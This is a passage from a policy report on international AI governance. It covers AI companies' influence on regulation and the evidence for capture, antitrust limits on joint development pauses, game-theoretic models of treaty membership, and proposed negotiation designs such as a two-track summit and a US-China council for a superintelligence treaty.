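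This is consistent with industry influence, but does not show how much the workshops contributed, and the American government also lobbied against the draft. The developers did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to "overreach" in the rest of the code (TechInformed).

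Euronews counted 26 early signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed in full, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The list included no leading Chinese developer.

The companies could influence the details and decide whether to sign, but a refusal matters less here than it did at Seoul because the AI Act still applies. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which reduces their paperwork and uncertainty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer that does not sign has to prove compliance in another way. This arrangement only works once a legislature has passed a law, which international negotiators cannot assume will happen.

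### Giving evidence to those who decide

On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, which had heard from Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in 2023. The Council may invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. These witnesses can answer questions but cannot vote or take part in drafting.

A briefing lets governments without a frontier developer hear directly from the companies. It also reaches rival governments at the same time. China was absent from Évian, but it has a permanent seat on the Security Council, so its diplomats could hear the same briefing as the Americans.

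An AI company that appears as a witness before the Security Council chooses which facts to present. The Council cannot search the company's records, and most of its members have few specialists who could notice what the company left out. The invitation also gives the company status that may help it elsewhere. A convener can reduce these problems by inviting independent evaluators to the same session and asking for written evidence in advance, so that governments have time to prepare questions.

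### How capture works

Campaigners who want companies excluded from negotiations argue that even a limited role leads to capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. This definition excludes good rules that companies persuade governments to adopt and bad rules that governments write without industry influence.

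In the oldest theory of capture, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established companies support overly strict rules because new competitors cannot afford to comply with them. Later work also covers companies that weaken a rule or prevent one altogether.

Suppose a government is considering whether developers should have to test new models for their ability to help someone make biological weapons. Companies could influence the result at several points:

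1. **Setting the agenda.** If companies persuade officials that the main issue is losing a race with China, the officials may ask whether they can afford any delay before they ask which tests would work.
2. **Controlling information.** Officials then need to know how long the tests take and what they find. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that policymakers who know they lack expertise ask the dominant companies for it, although those companies have an interest in the answer. A company could mislead officials without lying, by giving them only its most reassuring results.
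3. **Funding experts.** The officials may ask a university for a second opinion. Birhane and colleagues describe how AI companies pay academics through joint appointments, sponsor doctoral programmes and control the computing power that researchers need. An academic may avoid a critical project simply because it would be hard to do without a company's help.
4. **Hiring officials.** An official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it. Birhane and colleagues give the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in Mistral and an adviser to it.

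By the end, the officials may sincerely believe that a weak rule is the only practical one, even though nobody has bribed or threatened them. This makes capture hard to detect, because an official who reached the same view from good evidence would behave the same way.

### How strong the evidence of capture is

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, four of them in Europe, to find out which of these channels companies used in the United States. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts identified each of the most common channels.

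| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes policymakers defer to industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. Most worried about weak rules or none, and fewer shared Stigler's concern about excessive ones. The interviewees also suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, and people who disagree about what the public interest is will also disagree about whether a policy goes against it.

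The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of their answers. Wei and colleagues argue that interviews were still suitable because most information about industry influence isn't public.

Birhane and colleagues later looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They list 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection about industry influence, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, so the choice of articles strongly affected the results.

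The 27 mechanisms were also hard to identify consistently. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled disagreements by discussion. Some of the mechanisms, such as disregarding existing copyright or privacy law, may be serious misconduct but do not show that a company influenced a rule. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

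Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the narrower claim that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information in the United States. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

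These figures suggest that public comments alone don't give companies control of the evidence. But a citation count doesn't measure developers' unpublished knowledge. A company could describe an unpublished test result in a comment with no citations, or discuss it in a private meeting. According to Tran and colleagues, industry also has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

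Together, the studies make a good case that companies have several ways to influence AI policy. There is much less evidence about how often this influence has changed a rule, or whether it has harmed the public.

### What exclusion would cost

Governments would find AI companies harder to do without than tobacco companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security weaknesses, monitoring how customers use a model, and giving the model to the government for testing before release.

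Rules written without developers can also fail to cover the models they are meant to regulate. Ball notes that many rules used thresholds designed before reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training. Those thresholds would have missed the new models, even though the models were plainly at the frontier. A developer working on this kind of training could have warned the drafters, but it would also have had a commercial reason to keep quiet.

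Amodei argues that laws passed in 2023 or 2024 could have imposed pointless duties while missing the main risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take. His company, Anthropic, supported transparency laws instead and now wants binding rules. This account of the problem is reasonable, but Anthropic also benefited from the delay.

Governments don't have to offer companies a say in return for information. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. An international conference has no such power, but the governments taking part can use their own laws to collect evidence and bring it to the talks. The drafters could then learn what the companies know without having them in the room. This would require the American and Chinese governments to collect the evidence and share at least part of it with each other, which neither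 has agreed to do.

### Safeguards and their limits

A convener who consults companies can protect the talks from conflicts of interest. Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* recommends that people involved in rule-making declare theirs. Brookings, for example, discloses in its article on standards that Google and Meta donate to the institution, and states that donations did not influence the findings. Readers learn of the conflict but cannot tell whether it affected the argument. Declarations also miss jobs that people hope to get later. A waiting period before officials can join the companies they regulated would help, but it would make government work less attractive to engineers.

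The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes calls for binding rules on contacts between government and industry. Such rules could require officials to record every meeting with a developer and what the developer asked for. They would be hard to apply to informal conversations, and investors or trade associations could make the same requests for the developer.

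Separating fact-finding from decisions is another safeguard. Scientists can question companies and publish what they learn, and governments can then decide without the companies present. The UN's scientific panel partly follows this model. But companies still control the information if the scientists see only what the companies choose to release.

Independent access to models deals with that problem more directly. But the testing that developers agreed to at Bletchley Park in 2023 was voluntary, so a company could withdraw access or offer a version different from the one it uses internally. Private evaluators may also depend on the companies for income. Ball proposes letting several government-authorized private bodies compete to certify developers, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. A government could reduce the danger further by assigning an evaluator to each developer and paying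 for the work with a levy on the industry.

Balanced seats are meant to stop companies from dominating a discussion by outnumbering other participants. *Minding the AI Power Gap* (Gruver-Barr and LaForge, 2023) complained that AI talks mostly involved Western democracies and their allies, a few well-known academics and large technology companies. It called for experts from developing countries to have an equal seat. But equal seats do not give participants equal resources. A large developer can send a different specialist to every session, while a small charity may have one person for the whole process. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise in government and civil society, which would address this better than equal seats.

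Finally, conveners can publish the submissions they receive. Tran and colleagues could study American comments only because agencies publish most of them. Publication lets competitors and researchers challenge false claims, but companies have good reasons to keep some material secret, such as details that would help an attacker. Published submissions also don't show who influenced the result. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 American federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. If the drafters published the reason for each major change between versions, outsiders could at least ask whose proposal it was.

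### Why companies want different rules

Consulting "industry" through one representative would hide large differences between companies. The table compares what ten of them did with the three voluntary texts.

| Company | Published the framework promised at Seoul (by December 2025) | EU Code (September 2026) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | Signed |
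| Google | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Yes | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Nvidia | Yes | Not listed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Signed | Not signed |
| Amazon | Yes | Signed | Not signed |
| Mistral | No | Signed | Not signed |
| Zhipu AI | No | Not listed | Not signed |

Meta and xAI accepted the whole American accord, which has no legal force, but rejected all or part of a code linked to European law. This suggests that a convener can learn more from a signature when it has legal consequences. A convener can learn little from the absence of Mistral and Zhipu from the American accord, since all its signatories were American.

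Leading and trailing developers have different reasons to shape a rule. Leaders can better afford to comply with strict rules, and Gruver-Barr and LaForge objected to licences for AI models because they thought licences would protect large companies from startups. A trailing developer may want a threshold high enough to exempt its own models. One expert told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to raise the computing threshold in the AI Act.

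A rule can also favour closed models, which customers use through the developer's own service, over open-weight ones. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests and block dangerous ones. Ball points out that developers of open-weight models often cannot, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. A duty to monitor every user would therefore inconvenience developers of closed models and might be impossible for developers of open-weight ones to meet. But a broad exemption for open-weight models would let any developer avoid the rule by releasing its model's weights.

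A convener can use disagreements among AI companies to check their claims. If a leading developer says that a test is cheap, a smaller developer has a reason to provide evidence that it is not. If an open-weight developer asks for an exemption, rivals that keep their weights private have a reason to explain the danger of granting it. But rivals will not correct a claim that benefits all of them, so the convener still needs independent experts.

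### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law limits what companies can agree among themselves, even for safety. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are usually strict with competitors who agree to limit output. If three developers promised each other not to release a more capable model for six months, their customers would have less choice, and the companies could avoid spending money to compete. A court might treat them as a cartel even if they meant the delay as a precaution.

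A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to pause training. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court would not accept the defence that competition itself was harmful. The case concerned prices, so it does not settle how a court would treat a pause in AI training, but it gives a company's lawyers reason to worry.

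European law is somewhat more flexible. It can exempt an agreement that brings technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. An agreement to slow AI development would be harder to justify this way, because the companies would be holding back their most advanced products and the benefit would be a lower chance of an accident.

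The risk depends on what the companies agree on. Ball warns that even sharing safety information could cause trouble under competition law, and suggests that a government or private body act as an intermediary. A developer could report a dangerous test result to that body, which would warn the others without revealing release dates or business plans. The White House accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety standards. Such meetings are easier to defend if the companies discuss how to test a model than if they discuss when to release it.

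Companies that want a joint slowdown have safer options than a private deal. Each can pause independently, though without assurance that the others will follow. They can also jointly petition a government to restrict them all, which American law generally protects. The Defense Production Act also provides a defence under competition law for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, but the government would have to decide that an AI slowdown qualified.

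The clearest solution is for governments to agree on the limit and make it law. A developer that obeys a legal limit has not conspired with its competitors, and the law would also cover companies that refused to join a voluntary pause. If legislators instead choose to exempt private agreements, they should limit the exemption to specified safety measures, set an end date and let competition authorities see the companies' communications. Without these conditions, the leading developers could use a safety agreement to protect their lead over other developers.

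## Choosing how many parties to start with, and in what order

A legal limit on AI development binds only the developers within reach of the governments that pass it. But a few willing states could agree on strict rules quickly, while a larger group might sign only weak ones. Whether to start with a small group depends on the kind of rule and on how much damage a single outsider could do.

### Strict rules among few, or weak rules among many

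*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) recommends starting with few members. It argues that large agreements that began with few members tend to require more of each member than those that began with many. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) illustrates this reasoning with an example in which eleven states vote on a single limit that applies to all of them.

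Suppose eleven states are negotiating a limit on the computing power each uses to train frontier models. Without a limit, the first state would use 1 unit, the second 2, and so on up to 11, for a total of 66. If all eleven vote, the state in the middle decides and the limit is 6. The total falls to 51, assuming that states below the limit don't raise their use to meet it. If only the five most cautious states join, their limit is 3, but the other six carry on as before and the total is 63. The strict agreement therefore reduces the total by less than the weak one at first. It does better only if the outsiders later accept its terms, since a limit of 3 for all eleven would cut the total to 30. That is why Downs and colleagues would admit more states only as they become willing to accept strict rules.

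Gilligan argues that the conflict between a treaty's strictness and the size of its membership comes from giving every member the same limit. In his model, one state proposes a separate limit for each participant. Four states would each like to emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would like to emit 2, so without a treaty they emit 6. In a treaty of all five, the fifth state cuts only to 1.34, but the proposer cuts to 0.51 and the other three to 0.11 each, for a total of about 2.2. If the four leave the fifth out, it stays at 2. Without its modest cut, large cuts are less worthwhile for the three that didn't propose the treaty, so they cut only to 0.33 each and total pollution is about 3.5.

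However, the model assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it. The fifth state would be better off outside while the others cut their pollution, but under this assumption it can't stay out without blocking the treaty. Gilligan calls this a limitation, since real treaties usually take effect once a substantial number of states have ratified them.

Some duties in an AI agreement could vary by country. One country might add fewer chips than another, spend more on safety research or admit inspectors more often. A limit on the most dangerous capabilities is harder to vary, because rivals are unlikely to let one party train a system that the rest have promised not to build. So for the limits that matter most, stricter terms are likely to mean fewer members.

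The tradeoff between adding members and deepening cooperation can also appear later, as an agreement grows. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* makes this argument about the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which began with 23 members in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization. Both took decisions by consensus, so every new member could hold up the next round of tariff cuts. Trade figures are consistent with this argument, since both bodies increased trade most when they had the fewest members. But many later members were former colonies that, as Gilligan notes, entered almost automatically, so the smaller effect in later years may have had more to do with which countries joined than with how many. A convener who expects an AI agreement to grow should settle the voting rules and the conditions of entry while it is still small.

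### Why only four of ten states hold together

No court can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore asked what a treaty can achieve if it has to enforce itself. A treaty is usually considered self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In a simplified version, there are ten equal states. Each state that restrains itself loses 10 but provides a benefit worth 3 to every state, including itself. No state would do this alone, because it would lose 10 to gain 3. If all ten did it, each would gain 30 and lose 10, for a net gain of 20.

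| States that restrain themselves | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

Three members would lose by restraining themselves, so they would give up. With four, each member gets 2. If one left, the remaining three would give up and the leaver would get 0, so it stays. A fifth state would get 5 by joining but gets 12 by staying out. Larger coalitions fall apart for the same reason. A member of the full group of ten gets 20, but could get 27 by leaving while the other nine carried on. The coalition of four produces a total gain of 80 for the ten states, compared with 200 if everyone took part.

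Higher stakes can make matters worse. If each state's restraint were worth 6 to everyone, two members would be enough to make restraint worthwhile for them, and a third state would gain 12 by staying out but only 8 by joining. The total gain would be 100 out of a possible 500. Governments may therefore agree that AI is very dangerous and still leave restraint to a few others.

Barrett used two richer models. One determines the membership, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders together. In the other, states interact repeatedly and can punish a defector, but only in ways they would still want to carry out after the defection. He concluded from both that agreements of this kind can do little when many countries share the resource.

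Later work has questioned how general this is. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) points out that the consensus on small coalitions rests on examples with particular formulas for costs and benefits. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that a coalition can be large, and can grow over time, if its members cooperate only partially. The figure of four depends on the numbers chosen here, but the temptation to stay out and let others pay arises under a much wider range of assumptions.

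### A penalty for staying outside

A penalty for staying out can remove that temptation. A state outside a group of nine gets 27 minus the penalty, and it would get 20 by joining, so any penalty above 7 makes joining the better choice. The threshold is the same for the fifth state or the eighth, because a state that joins always gives up 10 and gets only 3 back directly.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, applied this idea to global warming. Each member of his club would keep a minimum price on carbon dioxide, such as $25 a ton, by whatever means it chose. Members would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He calls this an external penalty because it has nothing to do with emissions, just as a country might tax fish from a state that refuses to protect whales. A club also has to benefit each member, be able to penalize outsiders at little cost to itself, and be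 stable enough that nobody wants to leave.

Nordhaus finds that without penalties, ten identical countries would form five separate pairs, with an average carbon price only a fifth as high as it should be. In his simulations, a fairly low tariff brings high participation as long as the target price is no more than $50 a ton. Above that, membership costs too much for a small tariff to outweigh. A penalty can therefore make a club both large and demanding, but only if the target price isn't too high for the tariff.

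The simulations leave out much of politics. Nordhaus assumes that governments pursue their national economic welfare, and he describes the club as a blueprint that will never exist in pure form. The Climate Club that the G7 founded in 2022 has no tariff on non-members. Whether AI has an equivalent to that tariff is a separate question, but by the model's logic, any penalty would have to harm an outsider more than the outsider gains by refusing to restrain itself.

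### When one outsider can undo the benefit

In these models every additional member does some good. Suppose instead that each state gives up 10 by holding back, and gains 30 if all ten hold back but nothing if even one goes ahead. Full cooperation still leaves each state 20 better off, but the members of a coalition of four or even nine each lose 10.

No state wants to leave the coalition of ten, because it would give up 20 and get 0. But each state has to trust all the others at once. If it thinks each of the other nine has a 95% chance of keeping its word, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine do is about 63%, and restraint is worthwhile. At 85% each, the combined chance is about 23%, and restraint is not worthwhile. With only two other capable states, 60% each would be just enough. Even a state that trusts the others may not hold back if it hopes to win by going ahead alone,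 as in the two-player race.

Every state that could build the dangerous system during the life of the agreement has to be a party, or the parties need a way to stop it from doing so. States that couldn't build the system don't affect this calculation.

Real risks can fall between the two models. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody restrains them, again independently. The overall risk is 65%. If four of them hold back, it falls to 47%, a worthwhile reduction. If each developer's chance is 50%, the same four holding back reduces the overall risk only from 99.9% to 98.4%. A partial coalition therefore cuts the overall risk by a smaller proportion when each developer is more dangerous.

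For AI, the number of parties to start with depends first on the kind of harm. Fraud and fake images cause damage that adds up, so a country that restrains its developers reduces the total even if its neighbours do nothing. A system that escapes human control could harm everyone, whichever country it came from. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* gives the example of software for designing biological molecules. If a single country fails to prevent the publication of a tool that helps people make biological weapons, the consequences could be global. She adds that such software needs relatively little computing power, so many countries may already have the resources to build harmful versions. An agreement on this software would need far more parties than one on frontier models.

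The number of parties needed also depends on how long the agreement lasts. A one-year halt at today's frontier would have to cover China, which McGuire estimates is eight months behind. A five-year halt would also have to cover any other state that could reach that frontier within five years, and better algorithms would add to their number. A convener who can't recruit many states could propose a shorter agreement and recruit others while it is in force.

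Defences can also make a partial coalition useful. If members could repair vulnerable software before an outsider had a model able to attack it, that outsider would do limited damage. Nobody has an equally convincing defence against a system that outsiders have built and can no longer control, so for that danger it is safer to plan as if one missing developer could undo the agreement.

### Whom to approach first

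James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar at Harvard Business School, uses the term "sequencing" for choosing the order in which to approach possible allies. An early ally can make later ones easier to persuade, because they respect its judgement or want to trade with it.

The ten-state example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose each member of the club can impose a penalty of 1 on an outsider by restricting trade. Four members can impose only 4, which is less than the 7 needed, so the fifth state stays out. Eight members could bring in the last two, but the club never reaches that size. Now suppose two of the ten states have large markets and can each impose 3. A club of those two and two smaller states can impose 8 from the start. The fifth state would get 5 by joining and 4 by staying out, so it joins, and the rest follow.

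When the Montreal Protocol on ozone took effect in 1989, it had only 29 member states and the European Community, but together they accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption, according to Gilligan. An AI club could likewise start with the states that control most of the chips, the leading models or the largest markets.

If one outsider can undo an agreement's benefit, starting with the easiest recruits gives the last state leverage. Suppose nine states have committed and are waiting for the tenth. If each of the nine would gain 20 from the tenth state's signature, the tenth could demand up to 180 in concessions. Starting with the most difficult state avoids this, but the convener then has little to offer because no other state has agreed to anything. Conditional promises help with both problems because each state can commit early, with its duties beginning only when the others it considers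 essential have joined.

The convener also has to consider whether admitting one party would keep another from joining. China, which had insisted on entering before Taiwan, joined the World Trade Organization on 11 December 2001, and Taiwan followed three weeks later as a "separate customs territory". An agreement that relies on controlling chips needs Taiwan's cooperation, but Beijing would probably refuse to join a treaty that already listed Taiwan as a party. Making a separate arrangement with Taiwan, or letting it join after China under a similar name, might avoid the dispute.

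### When an early club hardens the excluded

Adan warns that states left out at the beginning may mistrust the result. She thinks this is why two agreements led by rich countries faltered, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. The cases are only partly convincing, because participants rather than excluded states ended both. The investment talks collapsed in 1998 after France withdrew, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Wider participation might still have produced better texts.

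International tax offers better evidence for her argument, although she uses it as an example on the other side. The plan for a global minimum tax on companies began in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, and the Group of 20. More than 130 countries eventually joined the plan, but many were still unhappy about where the rules came from. In November 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 125 to 48, on a proposal from African states, to start work on a separate tax convention.

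AI governance already has a rival forum in China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI governance bodies and texts, scoring each on who can join and on how much weight it gives to rights and safety versus sovereignty and economic development. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies made closing the gap between rich and poor countries a central aim, while six of the other seven did. The bodies that admitted members based on shared values were also the ones that put rights and safety first. WAICO combined membership open to any state with an agenda built around development.

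Guey and colleagues interpret this as "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge the existing ones. In June 2026, before WAICO's launch, they predicted that its members would come mainly from developing countries missing from the Western bodies. None of its 38 founders is a G7 or EU member, which fits that prediction. The scores depend on the judgement of the researchers, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and independent coders have not yet checked them. The comparison also can't show that exclusion caused China to act, since China might have wanted an organization in Shanghai even if it had a seat at every Western meeting. It does show that Western bodies left unmet a demand for help with AI development, which China could offer.

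Outsiders are more likely to join an early club if it publishes its conditions of entry, gives new members the same rights as founders and leaves parts of the text open to negotiation. Rules designed to preserve the founders' lead would probably put them off. For example, a limit on computing power that let current leaders keep their largest data centres but stopped others from building similar ones would be hard to defend as a safety measure, however good the technical reasons for it.

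### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models. Many of them are in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) prefer the term "Global Majority" for a similar group and describe how few places it has in the main AI forums.

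| Body | Members | From the Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 16 signatories by July 2025 | None, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate it |
| OECD | 38 | 4 |
| Global Partnership on AI | 29 in 2023 | 5 |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 | All UN members may take part |

The OECD figure comes from Okolo and Raji and the Global Partnership figure from Adan. Both count four OECD members, but Okolo and Raji include Chile where Adan includes Turkey, so small differences in these numbers mean little. The Council of Europe case shows that a place in the drafting does not guarantee a signature. Five Latin American states had a place, but none had signed a year after the text was adopted.

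One argument for inviting these countries early is that it would make the regime more effective. Adan argues that AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper, so a regime that excludes most countries will probably fail unless it later expands. Countries that take part from the start are more likely to stay committed, and they can object to wording that would make it hard for others to join. Some also have experience that frontier developers lack, for example in collecting and labelling training data.

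Some of these countries have leverage because their markets are large. India could make access to its consumers conditional on safety tests, as the European Union does. Data centres give these countries less leverage today, because the United States has almost half of the world's total, according to Okolo and Raji. But a country with cheap electricity and money to invest could host a developer that wanted to escape stricter rules elsewhere, so such countries are worth recruiting before that happens.

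Fairness also matters. In Nordhaus's model, a government that considers only its own losses, and whose country accounts for a quarter of the world economy and suffers a quarter of the damage, will choose a carbon price only a quarter as high as the world needs. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output. If AI accidents caused harm in similar proportions, an American government that counted only American losses would ignore about three-quarters of the damage. The countries that would suffer that damage have good reason to want a say, even if they could do nothing to prevent the accidents.

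One argument for starting with a small group is that fewer, more similar parties can reach agreement sooner and stay focused on safety. Only a few states now host the developers that create the greatest frontier risks. In the UN consultation, governments put help with skills and infrastructure ahead of safety. Those needs are real, but if every state took part from the start, a negotiation over emergency limits on training could stall while states argued about funding for computing centres.

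These arguments apply to different agreements. A one-year limit on frontier training could work without countries that could not reach the frontier in that time, and waiting for all of them to join could do more harm than good. A long agreement, or one on biological design tools, would need many of these countries as parties, so leaving them out of the drafting would create more problems than it avoided.

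Regional delegations could reduce the number of negotiators. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a common declaration on AI at a summit in Rwanda, which suggests that African states can agree on at least some aims. A few delegates could present such a shared position while the leading powers draft an agreement. Okolo and Raji insist that countries should be included from the design stage, rather than only invited to sign a finished text. Regional delegates would meet that demand only if they could propose wording and had time to consult their governments. Even then, a country that hopes to host large data centres may want different rules from a neighbour with unreliable electricity, and one delegate could struggle to represent both.

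## The designs proposed for AI talks, compared

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several designs for talks on AI. Some start with two states and others with every member of the United Nations. The designs also differ in who decides, who is consulted and what a state must do to join.

### A small core inside a wider summit

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park have no fixed membership. The host chooses the guests, and the list grew from 28 participants in 2023 to an expected 90 or more countries in Paris in 2025. Shortly before the Paris meeting, a paper led by researchers at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), proposed dividing the summits into two tracks.

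Track 1 would cover the governance of the most capable AI. The memo suggests 15 states and the European Union as possible members: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. A state could qualify through its AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its concentration of experts or its regulations. Members would review these criteria periodically. In Track 2, a wider group of countries invited by the host or the Track 1 members would discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

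Track 1 members would make most of the decisions. They would set their own agenda and choose each host two years ahead from the countries that bid. The host would set the agenda for Track 2 and have the final say over what its summit produces. A country in Track 2 could therefore attend every summit without any say in what Track 1 discusses.

Leading AI companies would join Track 1 as members or, if only countries can be members, as observers. As a member, a company might help set the agenda for rules on its own products. Two of the memo's 30 authors, Don Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart, worked at Google DeepMind. Their affiliation is relevant because the proposal would give Google a seat, but it does not show that Google influenced the proposal. Other authors worked at Chinese institutes, and the memo says that its authors do not all agree with every recommendation.

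Velasco and colleagues argue that a small group is more likely to reach concrete results, and that countries with fewer resources already have a place in global institutions. They also try not to drive away China, which belongs to neither the network of AI safety institutes nor the OECD. They warn that relying heavily on the network could make China feel excluded, and that China might not trust a secretariat at the OECD.

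The memo predicts that critics will call a selective group elitist, and its list gives them grounds. The list omits 13 of the 28 participants that Britain invited to Bletchley, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, and has no African or Latin American state. It includes all seven G7 countries, and the EU and its members hold six of the 16 places. China would rarely win a majority vote in such a group, though it could block decisions if they required consensus. The criteria are also loose enough that Israel and Switzerland, which both have many AI researchers, could fairly ask why Spain qualifies ahead of them.

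### A council of two that others join

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four members of its staff, contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

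An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Every new decision would need both countries' approval. The council would set the budget, approve short-notice inspections and appoint the head of a technical body, and either member could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten some limits immediately, but the tighter limits would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them.

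Other states would join as parties and accept the same limits but have no vote on the council. The council could invite some of them to its discussions and give them the secret information needed to take part. It could also add members. The draft does not specify which ones, but candidates would be expected to have significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Taiwan could make a separate arrangement, as it has for nuclear inspections, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

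If Germany joined without a vote, a German university would need China's permission for a fairly modest research project. The draft requires approval for any training run above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would pass that level in roughly a week. The university would have to report its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP altogether, a level that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already exceeded.

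Companies would have no seat on the council. Their governments would have to stop them from training larger models, and their researchers could no longer work on some methods.

The argument for starting with the United States and China is that neither can safely stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, developers in a third country might catch up in a couple of years. The two governments therefore have to recruit almost every other country eventually, but a council of two can change the rules faster than a large assembly.

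The two governments would still need a reason to trust each other. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Britain's with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. It acknowledges that superintelligence is a less clear and less external threat. This is a serious weakness in the comparison, because Churchill allied with Stalin only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. A government that waited for equally plain evidence about superintelligence might wait too long.

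The design does not require the two governments to agree to everything at once. MIRI's *Summary* describes a series of steps:

1. Both governments promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them together.
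4. They turn the limits into a binding agreement, which other countries join.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second step. Neither government has promised to give notice of training runs.

The vetoes could also protect a country that cheats, because the council's general rule on consensus would let the United States or China refuse to approve an inspection of its own data centre. By comparison, the executive council under the Chemical Weapons Convention can stop a challenge inspection only with a three-quarters majority. The draft partly makes up for the vetoes by having both countries keep watching each other with their own intelligence services, but smaller parties without such services would have to trust what the two told them. MIRI also reports the objection that countries may not join if a state outside the agreement could overtake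 them.

### Starting without the United States and China

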